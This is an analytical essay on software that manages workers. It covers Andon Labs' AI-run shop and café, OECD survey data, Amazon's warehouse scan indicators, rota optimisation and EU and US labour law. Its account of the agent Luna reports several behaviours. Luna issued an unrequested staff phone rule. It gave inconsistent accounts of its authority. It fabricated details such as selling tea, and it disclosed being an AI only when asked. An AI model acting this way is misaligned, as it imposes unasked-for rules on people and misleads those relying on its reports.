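An employer can restrict talk at some times of day and allow it at others. *Get a (social) life*, in Nature News, reports that the badge researchers found close-knit groups more productive, but that communication at the wrong time reduced productivity. Park measured how much less workers produced with a friend at the next workstation, while the bank changed when people took breaks without making the breaks longer. A program that controlled both seats and breaks could keep friends apart at the tables and send them to the canteen together, if the employer could cover their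 work. None of these trials tested that combination, although Taylor's ball inspectors worked under a similar arrangement.

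## What happened when language models managed shop and café staff

In the trials of talk at work, people decided what to change, and a computer at most assigned the places. In 2026 Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI systems in real businesses, let software decide. It put one language-model agent in charge of a shop and another in charge of a café, each with paid human staff. These trials are the most direct evidence so far on whether a program will devise rules for workers without being given a list of options.

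### A shop with one instruction

Andon Labs had previously let agents run vending machines. FeedBagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store* quotes the company's launch announcement, which said that this had become too easy for the best models. The company therefore signed a three-year lease on a shop in the Cow Hollow district and handed it to an agent called Luna, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 model. SFist (2026) reported that the only requirements were to spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026.

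The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna itself designed the brand, picked the stock (books, candles, prints and games), set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It used email, a phone line, a company credit card and the shop's security cameras. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post that Luna wrote on the thirteenth day of trading, adds the bank account, the sales and inventory data and the staff schedules to these tools. Luna also wrote the employee handbook.

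The agent, Luna, relied on people for physical work and support. Attendants greeted customers and restocked the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Andon Labs employees looked after Luna's software and approved some of its spending. The company was also the legal employer and guaranteed everyone's pay. It promised in its launch post, which Fortune (2026) quotes, that nobody's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgement alone.

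Luna hired staff by advertising on the job site Indeed and interviewing applicants by phone, and it offered some of them work after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science students who were curious about the experiment, because they had no retail experience. With some applicants, it disclosed that it was an AI only if they asked.

Luna also made mistakes that a human shopkeeper would be unlikely to make. It ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. SFist reports that it forgot to schedule any staff for opening day. The Next Web dates the failure to the day after, when Luna lost the rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in.

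### The phone rule

Moneywise, drawing on an NBC News report, described the episode closest to the policy in *Manna*. Luna saw on a security camera that an employee was using a smartphone during a slow period, then updated the handbook with stricter rules about phones during working hours. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told NBC, "We saw that and thought, wow, it feels dystopian."

Luna very probably devised this rule itself. There is no report that anyone asked for it, and Petersson's remark suggests that the founders learned of it afterwards. Luna's instruction mentioned profit but not phones. Luna picked out a behaviour that no sales log records, wrote a rule against it and issued the rule to staff. The word "stricter" may mean that the handbook already restricted phones, but Luna had written the handbook, so any earlier rule would have been its own too.

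Many shops restrict phones, and a model trained on a large part of the internet has presumably processed many staff handbooks, so the rule is weak evidence that Luna had worked out what would make the shop more productive. Luna could have copied a common handbook clause. Nothing in the published accounts indicates that it estimated how phone use affected productivity. It had seen one person on a phone, at a time of day when there was little else to do.

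Slow periods also seem to have been common. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which links to a report by a journalist who visited for the news site SFGATE, has "No Customers" in its headline. A worker who puts a phone away in an empty shop makes no extra sales. The worker might tidy more shelves or look more welcoming to passers-by, but might also get bored and find another job. No account of the shop compares sales, tidiness or resignations before and after the rule.

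Luna could not have learned much from such a comparison anyway. Suppose the shop takes $400 on an average day, with a standard deviation of $200, and the phone rule raises sales by 5 per cent, or $20. If the rule applies on n days and not on n others, the standard error of the difference is

200 × √(2/n)

Reducing this to $10, half the size of the effect, takes 800 days of each kind, or more than four years in total, which is longer than the lease. A chain with 100 similar shops could collect the same 1,600 shop-days in 16 days. So the trial could test whether an agent would come up with a rule and issue it, but with only one small shop, the agent had almost no chance of finding out whether the rule worked.

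Luna could still have chosen its rules better. In June two visitors from the Beth Israel Deaconess hospital, John Torous and Jill Noorily, tried to buy two mugs. Customers normally order by talking to Luna on a telephone, but Luna was offline, and the employee on duty could not accept cash or a card because nobody had authorised staff to take payments. The visitors then spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna, some with payment links that failed, and the mugs arrived broken. A handbook rule letting staff take cash during an outage would have secured the sale, and in a shop with few customers it would probably have been more useful than any rule about phones.

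### Seventeen late shifts

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss a worker. The company believed this was the first time an AI manager had done so, but cautioned in its post that it was "a single event" (quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator*, 2026).

According to TechFeed's summary of a report in The Decoder, under Luna's handbook three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal warning, and further lateness would lead to dismissal. The worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late when working alone. Luna formally recorded six of these late arrivals and let the other eleven pass. The worker had also bought personal snacks on the company card and left the shop floor without permission.

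Luna gave the worker warnings and arranged extra training over several months, but it had lost track of its own attendance policy. Eventually Andon Labs staff told it to search its memory for the policy and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, Luna at first recommended a formal warning, and recommended dismissal only after a staff member pointed out the earlier warnings and prompted it further. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Pirate Wires (2026) reported that Luna had advised them to do it in a conversation.

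Applying an attendance rule is enforcement, which should be the easiest of the three levels of autonomy. If the late arrivals were evenly spread, the third came on about the fourth shift, when a time clock and a counter, as in *Manna*, would have triggered the formal warning. Petersson said a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner.

Language models have not mastered the levels in order. Luna could write a new rule about phones but failed to apply an old one about lateness, while ordinary software is better at applying rules than writing them. An employer could easily use both, with a language model proposing the rules and a conventional program counting late arrivals. Luna's poor memory is therefore less reassuring than it seems, at least for rules that a computer can check by counting.

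Luna's record-keeping would also have undermined any attempt to learn from experience. Staff were really late for 74 per cent of shifts, but the rate calculated from Luna's formal records was 26 per cent. Suppose a new policy had halved the real rate to 37 per cent, and Luna had begun to record every case. The recorded rate would have risen from 26 to 37 per cent, and a program relying on it would have scrapped a policy that worked.

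### How much did Luna decide alone?

The Next Web concluded that "every decision of consequence so far has followed a human prompt". This is a fair description of the dismissal but not of the hiring, which the same article reports as Luna's own work and which was presumably consequential for the people hired. The original instruction to open a shop and make a profit could be counted as a human prompt, but every program with an objective has such an instruction, so by that standard no software could ever act on its own. The phone rule is a smaller exception, since the reported trigger was something on camera and not a request from a person.

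Luna gave differing accounts of its authority. In its post from the thirteenth day, it described making dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input. That week it had approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, and changes to employees' schedules. But it told Sherwood News in an interview that it took "policy shifts" to a board of Andon Labs staff for sign-off. If that was true, either somebody approved the phone rule or Luna didn't classify it as a policy shift.

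Luna's statements about itself are poor evidence in any case. After another interview, it emailed to correct its claim that the shop sold tea, and admitted to "fabricating plausible-sounding details under conversational pressure". It also included tea in the list of stock it gave Sherwood News. Complete logs from Andon Labs would be much better evidence of who approved what. But even if a person approved the phone rule, Luna would still have been the one to propose it.

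The people who worked under Luna disagreed about the experience. One told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had and called the manager "a damn near non-entity". He was more worried that Luna was failing to make the shop money. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reported that other workers found it "nauseating and disgusting" to have an AI manager. Luna had hired only three people before the dismissal, so neither reaction can be called typical. The first worker's account suggests that the phone rule had little effect on the working day, but no published account establishes whether staff obeyed it.

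### Mona and the baristas

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in spring 2026, managed by an agent called Mona. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that the agent was told to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, figure out the operational details, and ask for new tools if it needed them. Mona arranged the electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, and set up accounts with wholesalers. It also advertised for baristas, interviewed them by phone and hired two.

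*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, where the eggs would probably have exploded. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas began to display such purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

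Other errors made the baristas' jobs worse. One barista, Grzelczak, said that the pay was good but that Mona sent messages at all hours of the night, lost track of his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for supplies himself, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*. Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) adds that Mona booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff. Mona also scheduled a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, though the driver had no key or door code. A woman from Andon Labs who lived nearby looked after the till and the technical side, but she rarely came in.

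Mona apparently messaged the baristas whenever a question came up, including at night. There is no sign that it had calculated that night messages would get more work out of them. The intrusion was probably a by-product, like the isolation that staggered breaks caused at the American bank.

Mona was also lenient. Nextgov noted that it usually sided with the staff on small matters. Luna similarly tolerated a worker who was late three times out of four. In an earlier Andon Labs trial, reporters at The Wall Street Journal talked a vending-machine agent into giving away its entire stock. Employees might likewise talk such an agent out of an unwelcome rule, which would make it poor at enforcing silence. However, part of the leniency may come from the instructions. Andon Labs told Mona to be easygoing, and an employer who wanted more items packed per hour would presumably leave that out.

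The café lost money at first. Whatschat, an anonymous site that reposts press material, reports that the café had taken just over $5,700 in sales by the time its budget had fallen from more than $21,000 to less than $5,000. Much of the spending went on one-time set-up costs. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that Google's Gemini lost $6,000 running the café before Andon Labs replaced it with OpenAI's GPT. Even a sharp improvement after the switch would not show that GPT was the better manager, because a new café has higher costs and fewer regular customers in its first weeks.

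### Would a stronger model manage better?

Project Vend, an experiment that Anthropic ran with Andon Labs, suggests that newer models and better tools help with the commercial side of running a shop. In the first phase, in 2025, an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. Anthropic reported that Claudius lost money, once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let employees goad it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. For the second phase, the partners upgraded the model, added a customer database, inventory tools and payment links, and expanded the project to New York and London. The Next Web reported that revenue improved and most of the loss-making weeks disappeared, although Anthropic still found the agent worryingly naive about contracts and impostors.

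The model and the tools changed together, so the results don't show how much each contributed. Claudius also sold things to employees rather than managing them. Its progress makes it more likely that a newer Luna would order the right number of toilet-seat covers, but it is only indirect evidence about whether Luna's rules for staff would improve.

Developers have released several stronger models since Sonnet 4.6, and Luna may have been running on one of them by the summer. TechFeed names Claude Opus 4.8 as the model behind the dismissal, while The Next Web names Sonnet 4.6. If TechFeed is right, the upgrade didn't fix the memory problem. But memory in such a system also depends on how its builders store and retrieve notes. Luna could apply the attendance policy once somebody told it to look for one. An automatic reminder to reread the handbook every Monday might have had the same effect,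 and a programmer could have set it up in a few minutes.

Coverage since September has mostly been about the shop's losses and the aftermath of the dismissal. KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* covers the aftermath. No one seems to have reported a trial in which an agent wrote rules for human staff, measured the effects and improved the rules over several months. Andon Labs didn't set out to run one. Petersson told Good Morning America that the purpose was to measure failure modes early, not to show that AI should run every store. The company had no similar shop under a human manager to compare with Luna's, and its agents managed only a handful of people.

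The company also decides which episodes become public. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing the start-up. That may be too harsh, since a company seeking flattering publicity would be unlikely to publicise the toilet-seat covers. But the start-up would prefer striking stories whether it wanted attention or wanted to sell tests of AI failures, so the phone rule may be unusual among many dull changes to a handbook.

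Andon Labs has since developed a method that could show how unusual Luna's response was. ZenML describes "digital clones", which copy the state of a real business into a simulation so that researchers can run the same situation many times. Researchers could show 100 copies of Luna the same employee using a phone, count how many write a new rule, then repeat the test with a stronger model or with instructions that mention staff welfare. They could not use the clones to measure the rule's effect on sales or resignations, because the employees would be simulated too. To measure that, someone would have to give an agent dozens of real shops, apply each of its rules in a randomly chosen half of them, and store the records outside the agent's own memory.

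## What workplace software does now and where the near-term risk lies

Software much simpler than Luna or Mona already does part of a manager's work for many millions of people, and it can cause most kinds of harm without generating new ideas.

The widest comparison between countries is an OECD survey, for which Ipsos questioned mid-level managers at 6,047 firms between June and August 2024. In the United States, 90 per cent said their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average was 79 per cent across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 per cent in Japan. Stan (2026) pointed out in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* that the gap between the United States and Europe is far wider for particular uses.

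| Firms that use software for | United States | Four European countries |
|---|---|---|
| Instructing workers (any tool) | 90% | 69% |
| Monitoring workers (any tool) | 90% | 67% |
| Tracking the speed of work | 72% | 15% |
| Monitoring the content or tone of conversations, calls or emails | 55% | 6% |
| Evaluating workers (any tool) | 90% | 35% |
| Rewarding good performance | 83% | 13% |
| Sanctioning poor performance | 67% | 4% |

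European firms mostly use software to organise work and check that it gets done, while American firms also use it to judge people. Stan reports that the OECD attributed the gap to differences in regulation. The OECD's policy brief lists regulation as only one possible reason, along with attitudes and negotiation between employers and staff.

The American answers are oddly uniform. More than three-quarters of the firms had ten or more of the fifteen tools listed, and very few had fewer than eight, so firms apparently had either none of the tools or most of them. Some managers may have said yes to every item, which makes the direction of the gap more reliable than its size.

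Estimates of how common algorithmic management is in Europe vary widely. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, compared several surveys from around 2024. In one, it affected 42.3 per cent of EU workers, from 27 per cent in Greece to 70 per cent in Denmark. In another, only 14.5 per cent of firms used it. Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI* puts the share at about a quarter of workers, based on a survey of more than 70,000 people. The newest figure is 42 per cent of small and medium-sized companies, from an October 2026 poll cited by Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, but it counts AI and algorithmic management together.

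Much of the variation comes from what each survey counts. A company of 500 people that uses software only to schedule its 50 drivers counts as an adopter in a survey of firms, but in a survey of workers only a tenth of its staff would report the software. The wording of the questions also affects the results. The 42.3 per cent comes from the European Working Conditions Survey, whose figures include anyone who said that a program did the task in question to at least "some extent", according to Eurofound's *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)* (2026). Together, the surveys of workers suggest that software does some of the managing for between a quarter and a half of people employed in the EU.

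### Advice that works like an order

The OECD counts tools that automate a manager's task fully or partially, so the 67 per cent of American firms in the table could include some whose software lists the slowest workers for a supervisor to deal with but dismisses no one. EPRS concluded that most current tools assist managers rather than decide for them, but that work often becomes more intense anyway.

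A target on a screen can make people hurry before any manager has decided anything. Supervisors may also lack the time to disagree with the software. A supervisor with 50 automatic warnings to review in an hour has 72 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to find out whether a conveyor had jammed. Among managers who used such tools, 27 per cent told the OECD that difficulty following the software's logic was a problem at their workplace, and 28 per cent said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision. A supervisor who can't follow the logic has little to go on except the recommendation. Even so, 60 per cent of the managers thought the tools had improved their decisions, though this was their assessment of their own work.

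### Scanners in Amazon's warehouses

Amazon's warehouses show how a company can manage a large workforce with a few simple measurements. *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, by Cheon and Erickson, draws on two years of research and 16 interviews with Amazon workers. Handheld scanners read the barcodes on products and workers' badges, and the system uses the scans to calculate a rate for each person. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that warehouses set the required pace in advance and that managers used workers' scores as grounds for sanctions or dismissal. The work the system tracked often differed from the work actually done, and people had to reconcile the two.

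A French court case made public some of the exact rules. The French data protection authority, CNIL, inspected Amazon's French warehouse business in 2019 and objected to three indicators, which PPC Land, a trade news site, described:

- "Idle time" records when a scanner has been inactive for more than ten minutes in a row during certain tasks.
- "Latency time" covers inactivity just before and after scheduled breaks.
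- The "stow machine gun" flags two scans less than 1.25 seconds apart while a worker is putting items into storage, because scanning that fast may mean a mistake.

In December 2023 CNIL fined Amazon €32 million because workers might have to justify every pause, according to Vie publique's *Surveillance des salariés* (2024), a summary on a French government website. Amazon appealed, and in December 2025 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, accepted all three indicators and cut the fine to €15 million. The court reasoned that the pace and idle-time measures went no further than the company's legitimate interests required, according to a summary by ACA-Europe (2026), an association of such courts. It still found that Amazon had broken the law by storing every indicator for 31 days without showing why it needed to.

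Because of its ten-minute threshold, the idle-time indicator misses five nine-minute pauses, which total 45 minutes, but records a single eleven-minute pause. It also doesn't record why a worker paused, so a chat with a friend looks the same as a delay caused by a broken shelf. A worker who often chats for a few minutes would not show up in this indicator but would still have a lower rate.

In all of these cases, the software enforces a threshold. There is no reported evidence that software chose ten minutes or 1.25 seconds, so people at Amazon presumably did. If a program varied the threshold and kept whichever value raised output most, the same scanner would be part of an optimising system.

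The ruling on storage could matter more for such a system than the ruling on the indicators. In the imaginary warehouse, a program needed 40 working days of records, about eight weeks, to estimate how much the packers in each pair slowed each other down. An employer who had to delete records sooner would find it harder to make these estimates. The program could get around the limit by keeping a running average for each pair and deleting the scans, but a regulator might well treat those averages as personal data too.

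### Rotas, calls and deliveries

Shift scheduling is the most familiar example of optimisation. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* mentions tools that shops use to create tasks for staff according to customer demand and the skills required. People choose the objective and the constraints, and the program finds the cheapest rota that satisfies them.

Unstable hours can follow from this without anyone wanting them. Suppose a shop with 20 employees needs 500 hours of work one week and 400 the next, and pays $15 an hour. A program that minimises the wage bill cuts everyone from 25 hours to 20. The shop saves $1,500, and each worker's pay falls from $375 to $300. The employer could prevent this by having the program minimise

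15 × H + k × |H − last week's hours|

where H is the total number of hours it schedules and k is a penalty for each hour of change. Cutting an hour saves $15 but adds k dollars, so the program keeps the hours steady whenever k is above 15. A rota program with no such term has in effect set k to zero. Somebody made that choice, perhaps without noticing.

Cheon and Erickson cite call-centre systems that prompt agents during a call to improve their tone of voice and telephone manners. Such a system enforces a standard if people defined a good tone, and optimises if it learned from past calls which tone led to the most sales. The 55 per cent of American firms that monitor conversations presumably monitor mostly those with customers. But an employer that can already analyse the content of conversations is close to having the data on talk that the imaginary warehouse lacked.

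The closest real equivalent of the policy in *Manna* comes from delivery and ride-hailing apps. Tech Policy Press lists, among the documented effects of algorithmic management on European platform workers, "deliberate design choices" by companies to hinder organising and communication between workers. If that description is right, people decided to keep the workers apart and the apps only carried out that decision. Some workers in the article felt they had more control than in other jobs because they could set their own hours. The article doesn't establish how many platforms hinder communication or how much less workers communicate as a result.

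### How much autonomy each harm needs

Speeding people up requires only a target and a counter, but it is less clear whether doing so is worthwhile. Meta-analyses by Siegel and colleagues (2022), Ravid and colleagues (2023) and König (2025) found no consistent improvement in performance from electronic monitoring, but found more stress. Few of the underlying studies followed workers over time. Aloisi and De Stefano cite research by Eurofound, the EU's agency for working conditions, that links algorithmic performance monitoring with exhaustion and conflict between work and family. Confounding could partly explain that link, since employers may most closely monitor jobs that were already the most stressful.

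The same simple rules can lead to injuries if people lift and reach too fast. A 2024 US Senate committee report found that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30 per cent more injuries in 2023 than the industry average, a finding Amazon disputed. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of tracking from the effects of heavier goods or more thorough reporting of injuries.

Software must optimise to cause irregular hours, but it can isolate workers with or without optimising. A platform can switch off a chat function, and a break scheduler can separate friends by accident, as at the American bank. Automated discipline requires only a time clock and a written rule. Tech Policy Press reports that platform workers in Europe have trouble getting redress when an automated decision goes against them.

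The evidence that workers object more strongly to software than to a human boss is weak, so their objections may not do much to limit these harms. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) describes a trial in which 382 people tried repeatedly to craft an iron pickaxe in the game Minecraft. After each ten-minute attempt, they received an evaluation and a wage that depended on it. Those with an AI manager tolerated lower pay without losing motivation. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites another online experiment that found no significant difference between AI and human managers in people's performance, motivation or sense of fairness. However, participants in a game don't have to live on the wage, and staff in real warehouses do resist, often while appearing to comply.

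Only one harm clearly requires software to devise rules itself: staff could be given a rule that nobody wrote or reviewed. The nearest reported case, Luna's phone rule, was fairly ordinary, but a less ordinary one, such as a ban on discussing wages, could reach staff the same way before anyone at the company knows it exists. A language model could also write different rules for every site each week, which unions and inspectors would struggle to keep track of. So far this harm has reached a few people in one shop, while the harms from enforcing and optimising could affect anyone who works with a scanner or an automated rota.

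### What the law covers

European law is strictest where the software manages people through an app. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) lists workers' rights to get information about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions. The directive also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and forbids platforms from processing workers' private conversations. Platforms must also give workers a private and secure way to contact each other, which is nearly the opposite of what Manna does.

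The directive covers only platform work, so it doesn't protect a packer employed by a warehouse. The main new law for conventional jobs is the AI Act of 2024. It classes AI as high-risk if employers use it to hire, promote or dismiss people, to allocate tasks according to behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate performance. Employers must arrange human oversight of these systems and tell workers about them. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data, such as their voices, except for medical or safety reasons.

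The Act is more likely to cover software the more autonomous it is, but most of the existing harm comes from simpler software. A devising program like Luna would certainly count as AI under the Act, and an optimising program might, depending on its method. But the Act's definition leaves out software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, such as a time clock that triggers a dismissal after the third late arrival. The OECD warns of this gap, and Stan notes that most of the tools in its survey are not AI.

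Data protection law also covers simple software, but it protects privacy. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that a system can comply with it and still set unreasonable targets or unfair shifts. The Amazon ruling supports their argument, since the company could keep measuring idle time and had to justify only how long it stored the results.

They want the proposed Quality Jobs Act to fill the gap with rules for every sector and every kind of software. Under their version, employers would have to assess a system's risks before and during its use, and would remain responsible for software they bought from others. Workers could demand an independent human review, and employers would have to suspend harmful systems. At the end of November 2026, Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission vice-president in charge, hoped the Commission would adopt its proposal in early December. The European Parliament and the member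 states would then have to agree on a text, so warehouse workers are unlikely to benefit soon.

American law protects workers less against monitoring but more against a ban on talking. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects talk about pay and conditions, whether or not workers belong to a union. It doesn't cover independent contractors, which is how many platforms classify their workers. Employers can generally require people to work during working time, and can restrict chatter if they don't single out talk about unions or conditions. A written rule against discussing wages, or against any talk during breaks, would probably be unlawful.

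Staggered breaks could keep the same people apart with much less legal risk. They would be illegal if the employer introduced them to stop staff from organising, and a manager's emails might prove that intention. Scheduling software has no intentions of its own, so if it staggers breaks to minimise the number of people on break at once, workers challenging the schedule would have to show why the employer chose that objective or kept it after seeing the result.

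Some American unions have negotiated their own contract clauses to protect workers from automated management and surveillance. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) surveyed unionised workers about these clauses. They can cover a simple counting program as easily as a language model, because the union and the employer can define the software however they like.

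### An experiment in three German firms

Employers may not have to sacrifice decent conditions for output, or output for decent conditions, if workers help to choose the software's objective. The OECD's *Exploring win‑win outcomes of algorithmic management* tested this idea in three German manufacturing firms, using a simulated management system whose settings affected both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and members of works councils, the elected bodies that represent German employees, discussed how the system should operate. They agreed on a design that they believed would preserve the productivity gains and improve the jobs.

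Aloisi and De Stefano summarise the experiment as showing that consultation preserved the gains, but the evidence for this is weak, because it is the participants' own judgement about a simulation. Nobody ran the agreed design on a factory floor and measured the output. German works councils also have a legal say over technology that monitors staff, so managers there have a reason to compromise that many American managers lack. The OECD paper calls for larger studies in more sectors and countries.

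The result is still plausible, because workers know things that the software doesn't record. Packers could explain that newcomers learn from the person beside them, and they might accept seats away from their friends in return for a shared break. An optimising program could not devise this trade, which people could agree on in an afternoon meeting.

Almost two-thirds of the managers in the OECD's survey also said that their firm consulted workers or their representatives about these tools, but how much influence this gives workers depends largely on when it happens. Finunions, the Brussels office of the Finnish trade unions, insists in *Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working life* (2026) that workers must have a say before a technology arrives. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that workers have no real influence if they hear about a system only shortly before it is installed,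 and they want unions to bargain over its design.

### Do AI managers distract from ordinary software?

People who defend workers' interests mostly want attention on the tools that employers already have. Aloisi and De Stefano complain that debate about AI at work focuses on jobs that might disappear, when the more immediate issue for millions of people is what happens to the jobs they keep. The same complaint applies to stories about a chatbot running a gift shop. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, called existing adoption rates "alarming" in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025).

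Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs takes the other side, saying that Luna's shop is meant to measure failures early. Masters and colleagues likewise treated AI managers of human teams as a problem to research now. The case for starting early is that employers may not undo an arrangement once it is in place, as with the American bank's staggered breaks.

The two sides disagree less about the facts than about whether rules for today's software would also control future software. Many would. Rules that require employers to tell workers what data a system uses, or that hold employers responsible for bought-in software, apply to Luna as well as to a scanner. But a right to human review usually applies only after a decision about one person, such as a dismissal. A new handbook rule affects everyone without such a decision, so there may be nothing to appeal against until somebody breaks it. An assessment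 made before the system was installed would not have covered the rule either, because the rule did not yet exist.

The present tools deserve most of the attention of regulators and unions because they affect so many people. Protecting staff against programs that devise their own rules would take little extra work by comparison. A named person would have to approve every new rule before it reached staff, and the employer would have to record who or what proposed it. Andon Labs could have applied both requirements to Luna from the first day.
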